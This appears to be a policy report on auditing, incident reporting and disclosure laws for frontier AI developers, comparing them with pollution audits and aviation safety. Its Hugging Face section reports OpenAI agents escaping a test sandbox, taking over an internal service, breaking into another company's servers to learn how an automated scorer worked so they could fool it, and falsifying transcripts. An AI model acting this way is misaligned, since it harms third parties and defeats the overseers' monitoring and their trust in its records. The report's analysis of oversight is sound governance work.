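Companies probably responded to more of the serious findings than the study's 14%, perhaps many more. A developer may fix a flaw without announcing it, particularly if an announcement would help attackers, or may include the fix in its next model without crediting the evaluator. Some findings may also have duplicated what the company already knew. But when an evaluator reports a flaw and hears nothing, neither the evaluator nor a regulator can tell whether the company fixed it or ignored it. A duty to reply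 within a fixed time, as in the Digital Services Act, would help them find out, and the reply could go to the regulator in confidence if the flaw was dangerous.

### Evaluators inside frontier companies

Anthropic has gone further than Facebook did by giving outsiders continuing access to its internal work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators need expertise and independence and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

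A week later, the law professor Evelyn Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questioned whether this approach would create meaningful oversight. Just Security, the website that published the article, summarises it as a call for more work to make the evaluation of frontier AI "meaningful, viable, effective, and transparent". There are good grounds for doubt, because Anthropic has powers that a plant under Gujarat's new system did not have. It chose its own evaluators, decided how much access to give them and, under its chief executive's September proposal, keeps the right to redact some material.

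Who counts as independent is also unsettled. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic and other companies signed in September 2026, calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these terms undefined. A firm could therefore help design a developer's safeguards and then certify them.

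The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, had proposed a stricter test earlier that month. Its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, asks frontier companies not to own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or offer payment that depends on the findings. Accenture may not pass this test, because in December 2025 it announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to business customers, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. An unfavourable report could endanger this business even if Accenture owns no Anthropic shares.

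Nonprofit evaluators have less reason to worry about fees. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. But nonprofits still depend on companies for access, without which they have little to evaluate. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says developers may engage outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". If the developer chooses those times, an evaluator that publishes an embarrassing report may wonder whether it will be invited back. In the condition for honesty, R is then the value of future access rather than future fees.

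The blogger and researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the evaluators are compromised in other ways too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces staff who have moved between AI companies, evaluators and the charities that fund them. The head of the evaluator Guidelight, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman argues that the Evaluator Forum's detailed standard on independence overlooks recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, cannot deal with the incentive created by the prospect of future access, and allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

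These criticisms give reasons an evaluator might be biased, but none identifies a biased report. The researchers in Gujarat could measure bias because they had a second reading of every pollutant they compared. Readers of frontier AI evaluations often lack the information they would need even to look for bias. *Audit Cards* (2025) reviewed existing evaluation reports and found that most left out important context, such as the auditors' conflicts of interest and how much access they had. Publishing this information would take evaluators almost no money or effort.

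Working inside a company puts a subtler pressure on auditors. Chiodo, the mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who have a desk and go to the Friday drinks come to see the staff as friends, and Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Some psychologists have argued that auditors deeply involved with a client cannot stay impartial. The Gujarat results suggest that incentives can overcome a good deal of bias, but those auditors visited each plant for about a day, three times a year, and evaluators who spend months in an office face stronger pressure.

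Nuclear power is a closer comparison. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed resident inspectors at power plants, where they see the same staff every day. But the commission employs and pays them and normally moves them to another site within seven years, and a plant's owner cannot send them away.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Weak point for frontier AI |
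|---|---|---|
| Central payment | The company no longer controls the fee | Auditors may still want access, or a job |
| Random assignment | The company cannot choose a lenient auditor | Few firms are qualified, and they have different specialities |
| Rotation | No auditor depends on one client for long | Each new team has to learn the company's systems |
| Accreditation | Unqualified firms cannot sell audits | It tests competence more than honesty |
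| An inspector of auditors | Auditors risk exposure for careless or false work | The inspector needs a way to tell whether a finding was right |

Gujarat's old system had forms of rotation and accreditation, but auditors still misreported on a large scale. Both may be useful, but they are weak substitutes for changing who chooses and pays the auditor. Rotation could also lower k, because auditors would have to leave just after learning how a developer's systems fit together. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business. A reasonable compromise might be for a frontier developer to keep one auditor for three years and have no say in choosing the next.

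A central fund would not need to be expensive. The most demanding audits Brundage and colleagues describe cost roughly several million dollars a year, about 0.01% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its recent rate. But the fund would be hard to set up because it requires a law or a binding agreement. Illinois will require large developers to have outside audits from 2028, but the developers will commission the audits themselves, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

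Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with government approval of its standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, which would give auditors less reason to go easy on a company in the hope of a job there. The new body should probably begin with the findings it can check, such as whether auditors read the logs they cited and conducted the interviews they described. These checks would catch AI auditors who skip the work, like the auditors in Gujarat who never took a reading, while researchers develop better ways to check judgements about a model's intentions.

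The main objection to strict independence is that it would exclude many of the few people who can do the work. Most experts on frontier models have worked for a frontier developer, taken money from one, or accepted grants from donors who invest in AI. Suppose a team of former insiders would find 80% of breaches, and a team with no ties to the industry would find 30% and report them all. The regulator would learn of more breaches from the insiders as long as they reported more than 37.5% of what they found. If they were only as truthful as Gujarat's auditors under the old system, who reported about 35% of breaches, the regulator would learn of 28% of breaches from the insiders, slightly less than the 30% it would learn of from the independent team.

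Nobody knows the real figures for AI, but the Gujarat results suggest a way to avoid the choice. The same audit firms reported more truthfully when someone other than the plants they audited assigned and paid them, so a regulator can improve h without replacing the experts. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that several organisations could share an audit. Former insiders could then run the tests, while people without ties to the developer decide what the report concludes.

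Auditors' shareholdings need a separate rule. A former employee may own shares in the developer worth far more than any audit fee, and a bad report could lower their price even if auditors are paid centrally and assigned at random. A ban on owning shares would exclude far fewer experts than a ban on past employment, because experts can usually sell their shares.

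## Reporting and investigation after something goes wrong

After an AI system fails, a prosecutor tries to establish who broke a rule, and a safety engineer tries to work out how to prevent the next failure. Both need much the same evidence. But someone who fears a fine will call a lawyer and say as little as possible, while prevention depends on people reporting mistakes early and candidly, even those that hurt nobody.

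### How aviation separates learning from blame

On December 1, 1974, TWA flight 514 descended too early on its way into Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had passed the warning on to other airlines.

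In 1976 the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to collect reports of such near misses. Pilots and controllers send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days will usually escape a fine or suspension from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but crimes and accidents are not protected.

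The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, investigates aviation accidents. Under international rules, the only purpose of these investigations is to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Airlines must notify the board of an accident immediately, and airliners carry recorders built to survive a crash. The board can issue subpoenas. It lets the airline and the manufacturer take part because they know the aircraft best, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers. It publishes its findings and recommendations, and the FAA must respond to the recommendations within 90 days but can reject them.

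US law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, but victims can still sue using other evidence, and the FAA can still penalise an airline.

The board also controls what the public learns while it is investigating. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. When Boeing gave journalists details of the investigation that June, the board cut off the company's access to investigative information. Records can go missing even in aviation. In this case, the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten its audio of the event, and Boeing could not produce documents showing who had removed the panel at its factory.

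AI incidents are harder to detect and investigate than aircraft accidents. A plane crash is hard to miss, but an AI agent can misbehave for weeks among thousands of others without anyone noticing. The law defines an aircraft accident by death, serious injury or substantial damage, but many alarming AI failures involve none of these. A model may also act differently each time investigators run it, whereas wreckage stays as it fell.

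### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation left their test environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Most of what the public knows about who noticed and when comes from OpenAI's technical report of August 26.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
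| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff decided that the test could go on |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They shut the service down, kept a copy of its storage, made repairs and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face, whose own security team detected and stopped them | Hugging Face began an investigation and reported the attack to law enforcement |
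| July 16 | Hugging Face did not know whose AI model was responsible | It disclosed the attack publicly |
| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in its own network | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence that matched Hugging Face's | It told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | | OpenAI publicly identified itself |

OpenAI had signs of trouble about six weeks before the break-in, but the people who saw them did not connect them. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise how significant the message board was. On July 17, after reading Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

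Luck also played a part in the discovery. The July 19 alert concerned an attack by agents on OpenAI's own network, and that attack had not contributed to the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to recognise its part in the incident. Hugging Face might still have traced the break-in, because it had found an OpenAI address during its own investigation.

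OpenAI's first statement (2026) mentioned none of the earlier warnings. The August report included both the warnings and the extent of the damage. Agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they had been able to read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

A summary published the same day, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), concedes that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. OpenAI already monitored some models' written reasoning, but not in these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false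 alarm, whereas the default on June 27 was effectively to let the activity continue.

### What METR could and could not check

OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day as OpenAI's report. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

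The team received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the team back twice. Before the last visit, the team pointed out that its data were incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set of transcripts.

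The investigation changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI had said in July that its models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers but believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. A developer relying on the first explanation to prevent another attack might have secured its answer keys without addressing the agents' motive.

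But OpenAI set the terms, which limited METR to the period from June 26 to July 13 and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, OpenAI's internal investigation, and its planned repairs. METR could therefore explain a good deal about why the agents acted as they did, but not whether OpenAI's managers had responded properly to the warnings, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

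The evidence had gaps as well:

- The researchers could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they relied on the company's word that the transcripts were unredacted.
- They could not question the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had withdrawn it.
- Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications METR found were obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones.
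- Nobody could read so much material in six days, so the team relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR caught them making errors and could not exclude the possibility that they had lied.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the broad terms of the investigation. METR reported that, apart from cases it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also said it was aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing. METR stands by its findings, and it deserves credit for disclosing the pressure. NTSB investigators do not face the same pressure, because an airline cannot decline the next investigation.

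Some important claims come only from OpenAI. The company built a new test after the incident and found that agents can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. If that is right, the public products are much safer than the models in the incident. Confirming this would require access to the models and the test, and METR's investigation did not include checking claims in OpenAI's report.

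### What outsiders could have learned alone

| Fact | Who made it public | Could outsiders have learned it without OpenAI's help? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Yes |
| The agent belonged to OpenAI | OpenAI | Probably, from Hugging Face's evidence |
| The attack also hit a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs | Modal's technology chief | Yes |
| OpenAI took about a week to notice | Reuters, then OpenAI | Only through a leak |
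| Staff had seen warning signs | Reuters in part, then OpenAI | Only through a leak |
| The agents wanted to fool the scorer | METR, using OpenAI's records | No |

Victims can usually report what happened to them, but only the developer or its staff can report what the developer knew beforehand. Even the first fact in the table depended on Hugging Face choosing to publish quickly. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's announcement, in which the company said it did not know which model had powered the attack.

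If an agent misbehaves entirely inside its developer's network, there may be no victim to report it. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and warned that other companies' silence did not mean they had had none. Within weeks, Meta also said that one of its models had hacked a real system during testing, Axios reported. The number of public incidents therefore probably depends as much on developers' willingness to disclose them as on how safe their systems are.

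Early accounts can also spread before anyone checks them. On August 3 the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in 14 other states wrote to OpenAI, repeating the explanation that its agents had wanted to steal an answer key. The letter's requests were more useful than its explanation. The offices asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop tests of advanced hacking until it could show it could run them safely. OpenAI had disabled the test in question two weeks before the letter.

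Preserving evidence can conflict with containing the damage, because nobody can leave a hijacked network running for investigators to examine. When OpenAI rebuilt the damaged service in early July, it cleared the agents' message board, but staff had preserved the storage first. The attorneys general sent their letter three weeks after the break-in, which would have been too late if OpenAI had wiped the evidence during the repairs. A rule requiring developers to copy evidence before cleaning up would be more useful than a letter sent afterwards.

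So far, officials have mainly demanded information. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24, and California served its own in September. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported a third on November 2, a year after Delaware approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. These offices can compel answers to the questions that METR's terms left out, such as why staff let the June test continue. But they aim to enforce the law, so OpenAI has good reason to answer them more cautiously than it answered METR.

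OpenAI imposed the most severe known consequences on itself. It locked away the model responsible, paused some training and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Another developer could have done much less.

### Which incidents companies must report

The state and European rules that require developers to report incidents differ in what sets off a report and how quickly it is due.

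| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation rules | Accidents and certain serious incidents | Immediately | NTSB |
| California's SB 53, in force | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State emergency office, or another authority in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours | State government |
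| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days after becoming aware | EU AI Office and national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days after becoming aware | EU AI Office and national authorities |

KQED concluded that California's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The law covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but not when this happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit" the behaviour. KQED read that exception as applying to OpenAI's test. This reading is open to dispute, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking and did not want its agents to evade its own controls. Even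 so, a company's lawyers could reasonably argue that the law did not require it to report one of the most serious AI incidents on record.

The European code fits better, since the attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI has signed the code, and if the five days for reporting ran from July 20, it had until July 25. The code gives the public no way to check whether OpenAI met the deadline, because such reports are confidential.

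All these AI deadlines start when a company discovers an incident or becomes aware of it, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time than one that watches closely. OpenAI could say that its deadline ran from July 20, even though staff had seen agents break the rules in May. Lawmakers could start the deadline when a competent developer should have noticed the incident, but a court might need years to settle when that was. A simpler remedy is to require developers to monitor their systems and preserve the alerts, so that an investigator can see what staff knew and when.

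A second OpenAI incident fit none of the categories. The company's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks without disclosing it. OpenAI replied that it had treated the posts as misalignment rather than a security breach, where misalignment means behaviour its developers did not intend. According to SiliconANGLE, the company admitted that neither it nor the wider industry had a standard for reporting misalignment.

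On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour, along with six reports of incidents from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for raising safety issues. This is better than not disclosing incidents, and other developers can copy it. But the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI decides which incidents qualify and can change or abandon the framework.

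Lawmakers could define reportable incidents by what an agent did, regardless of how much harm followed. They might require a report whenever an agent enters someone else's system without permission, escapes its test environment or tampers with the records of its own actions. Investigators can establish these facts from logs, whereas experts may disagree about whether an incident "materially increased catastrophic risk". Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report an incident in May.

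The drawback is a larger number of reports, many of them trivial. METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log all incidents systematically and investigate only the most serious in depth, preferably with independent researchers. Aviation has a similar system, in which NASA collects many short reports and the NTSB spends months investigating a major accident.

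### Protecting people who speak up

When a company decides not to report, its employees may be the only other source of information. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, Reuters revealed that OpenAI had taken a week to notice the attack, and OpenAI's own report confirmed this a month later. The attorneys general based much of their letter on the same reporting, including claims that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data.

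California's act protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must offer them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates. An engineer who noticed the message board in May might not have qualified, because their job may have been to build models and the danger may not yet have looked catastrophic. The act does not protect people who talk to journalists.

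European law goes further. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff. It also protects people who go public in some cases, such as when the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. However, it applies to breaches of the law, so it may offer little help to an employee who wants to report something dangerous but legal.

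Companies can fill some of these gaps themselves. In January, OpenAI (2026) published a revised *Raising Concerns Policy* that lists intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct and encourages people to report early even if they are unsure. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, welcomed the timetable: an acknowledgement within two business days, an update within 30, and a check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after the case closes. It also noted that the policy does not make clear whether the experts who review safety concerns come from outside the company.

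Whistleblower protection is for cases where the right people know about a problem and do nothing. It would not necessarily have stopped the Hugging Face incident. No public account suggests that managers silenced the team that saw the message board. The information did not reach the right people, and fixing that takes clear rules about whom to tell and who can stop a test.

### Do penalties discourage reporting?

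The main objection to punishing companies for incidents is that the companies will hide them. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $50 million in delays and legal fees, while hiding it would cost $200 million if anyone found out. A developer that cares only about money will report if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 25%. Now add a $100 million fine for the incident itself, which the developer must pay whether it reports the incident or is found out. Reporting now costs $150 million and exposure costs $300 million, so the developer will report only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 50%.

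The same $100 million penalty has the opposite effect if it applies only to concealment. Reporting still costs $50 million, but exposure after concealment costs $300 million, which lowers the threshold for reporting to about a 17% chance of exposure. Whistleblowers and auditors raise that chance, while protection for those who report lowers the threshold only to the extent that it reduces the cost of reporting. A regulator can therefore combine compulsory reports, limited protection for those who report, and a heavy penalty for hiding an incident.

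A 2001 Danish law made it an offence for air traffic controllers not to report incidents, and protected them from punishment for what they reported. *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003), by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of the Danish air traffic service, describes a rise from about 15 reports a year to more than 900 in the first year under the law. The increase shows that the old system had missed most of what controllers knew, though it does not prove that flying became safer.

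The Danish result may not carry over fully to AI, because the law protected individuals, while a frontier developer is a company with lawyers and investors. Anonymity would also be hard to provide. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but readers would quickly guess which of a handful of developers had lost control of 1,200 agents.

Protection can also go too far. If reporting an accident removed all liability, a reckless developer could skip its safeguards, report the resulting accident and pay nothing. The rule could instead bar a regulator from using the report itself as evidence of fault, but still let it prove the case from logs and testimony, and let victims sue. It could also protect employees more than their employer. The person on call on June 27 had to decide quickly about something few people had seen before, and should be able to explain that decision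 without fear of dismissal. OpenAI had more time to decide who could stop a test and whether to monitor it properly, so it has a weaker claim to protection.

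## Laws that require disclosure and audits

Incident reports reach a regulator only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed. Several governments now also require frontier developers to disclose information routinely, and Illinois will soon require an outside auditor to check it. But a developer could obey such a law without disclosing anything important. One way to judge each law is to pick a fact that a regulator would badly want to know and ask whether the law would require a developer to reveal it.

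The Hugging Face incident provides such a fact. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the break-in. Executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. The newspaper learned this from company emails.

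The main arrangements differ in who does the checking and how much the checker can see.

| Arrangement | In force | Who checks | What the checker can see | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Attorney general | Published documents, confidential summaries, and anything a subpoena obtains | $1 million per violation |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | European Commission's AI Office | Documents on request, and the model itself | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
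| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Attorney general and a new state office | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | An auditor the developer hires, then the attorney general | Auditor: all material reasonably necessary. State: a redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | An auditor the company hires, and its own board | Whatever the company agrees to show | None |

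### Disclosure backed by fines

The three state laws share their main definitions, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such a model and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

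The laws cover catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

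These definitions leave a lot out. A bank's agent that altered a few thousand payslips would fall far below the threshold, as would a model that contributed to one death in each of a thousand separate incidents. The computing power figure can also go out of date. If better methods halved the operations needed for a given level of ability, a model that took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations could have an equally capable successor that took 7.5 × 10²⁵, and the developer would not have to publish a report on the successor.

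SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must keep the unredacted text for five years. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

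A developer in OpenAI's position could meet all these duties without mentioning its staff's warnings. A transparency report covers a model at release, so it need not describe the conditions in which the company tested an unreleased one. The quarterly summary is more promising because it covers internal use, but the company writes it. The company could sincerely report a low risk of catastrophe, since a break-in at another company is far less serious than killing 50 people, and an official who read that summary would have no reason to ask for the emails.

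Lawyers outside the state government may still find the act useful. Duball reports that the plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face incident cite it to argue that the autonomy of OpenAI's agents is no defence.

New York's RAISE Act is mostly the same law, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a larger penalty for repeat violations. It also requires large developers to register with the state every two years. The most useful addition may be a new office to oversee these developers, in the department that supervises New York's banks and insurers. Disclosures achieve little unless someone is responsible for reading them, comparing them with earlier ones and asking about the differences.

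### The European Commission's wider powers

The EU demands more information and can do more to check it. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give it to the Commission's AI Office on request, inform companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training data. The Act includes exemptions for some open models.

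Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Their developers must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing if its abilities are comparable, which largely solves the problem of the threshold becoming outdated.

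On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, with access that may extend to the source code. It can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and it can fine a company for refusing access.

For a developer with $60 billion in annual revenue, the largest possible European fine would be $1.8 billion, or 600 times the highest penalty in New York or Illinois. In the earlier deterrence example, the examiner was imperfect, so the expected cost of a fine was only a fifth of its size. At that rate, the American maximum would deter breaches worth up to $600,000, and the European maximum would deter breaches worth up to $360 million.

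The code of practice, published in July 2025, offers developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the act. Most of the leading Western developers signed it, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that has not signed must show its compliance in some other way.

Signatories to the safety chapter must write a safety framework and send the AI Office a detailed report on each model with systemic risk. They must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help increase the supply. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

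A fully compliant developer could therefore tell the AI Office a great deal and the public very little. Even the AI Office might not have learned of the staff warnings at OpenAI. It could request security records and internal emails, but only if it knew enough to ask for them. The act also excludes research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, so the Commission would find it harder to act if an unreleased model escaped from a test. California's quarterly summaries at least cover models used inside the company.

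### How "trust but verify" should work

California deliberately chose a lighter law. In a November 2026 Carnegie report, Ziosi and others describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so quickly that acting too early may lock in policies that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. They present SB 53 as a way to act and learn at the same time, an approach that the California Report on Frontier AI Policy had already outlined.

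The state trusts companies to design their own risk practices because the companies have most of the expertise. In return, the companies disclose the evidence behind those practices, and lawmakers write better rules using what public bodies can verify. If verification fails, lawmakers will base the next rules on the companies' own description of the risks.

Verification is the least developed part of California's approach. SB 53 gives no state official a routine right to test a model or inspect a developer's records. The attorney general can issue a subpoena, but normally does so only after something has aroused suspicion.

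The Carnegie report identifies three kinds of unfinished work:

- California needs more people and organisations that can evaluate frontier models and assess what developers claim about them.
- The government has to receive enough information about serious incidents. The exception for behaviour that a test was designed to elicit may already have let one of the most serious go unreported.
- The state must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make systems improve very rapidly. A quarterly summary would be of little use if a developer's models changed greatly within a week.

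Officials also have to decide which companies the rules cover, how much detail a safety framework must contain, and which incident reports need attention first. The level of detail matters most for verification, because nobody can prove that a company broke a promise to do what it considers appropriate. If a framework named the security checks required before a dangerous test, an investigator could find out whether the company had done them.

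Verifiers without ties to the industry will be hard to find, as the careers of the report's contributors show. One member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic, another has moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois went further with the first American law to require outside audits of large frontier developers. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 7. Starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later, a developer must hire an auditor every year to assess whether it has substantially complied with the act.

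According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as polluting plants did under Gujarat's old system.

The auditor is entitled to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises or forbidding notes and copies. These rules protect secrets but would make it hard for anyone to recheck the auditor's work later.

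The report must describe any material departures from the act, explain them and recommend improvements. It must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have the power to do their job. It must also disclose the auditors' methods and conflicts of interest and name everyone who took part. The lead auditor must sign it. These requirements would provide much of the context that evaluation reports have usually left out.

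An auditor in Illinois would be much more likely than a reader of California's disclosures to learn of the warnings at OpenAI, because an auditor who interviewed the security team and asked whether it could stop a test would probably hear about them. If the company's framework had promised security checks before such tests, the auditor would have to describe any failure to carry them out. Otherwise, the company could have complied with the act without doing the checks, and the audit would mention the problem only if the auditor chose to raise it when assessing internal controls.

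The state may still not learn of a serious finding in the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer also sends a redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and keeps the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. Regulators could demand the full report if they knew it contained a serious finding, but they might not be able to tell from the redacted copy whether it was worth a legal fight. The act also exempts some information from Illinois's freedom of information law, so journalists may not be able to obtain it either.

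Lawmakers could fix this by requiring the developer to send the full report to the state in confidence. The state already has staff to receive such material, and large developers pay fees to cover the system's running costs.

If an audit finds departures, a penalty still requires a lawsuit, which only the attorney general can bring. The audit makes suing easier by giving the attorney general a list of the departures, written by someone who has seen the evidence.

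A developer that skipped the audit would be easy to catch, because no report would appear on its website. If the attorney general won the maximum penalty in nine cases out of ten, and each missed audit counted as one violation, the expected fine would be $900,000 for the first missed audit and $2.7 million for each later one. Both amounts are more than a limited audit costs, so the fine encourages developers to get an audit, but it doesn't encourage them to get a good one, because a thorough audit may cost more than the first fine.

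### Registering auditors

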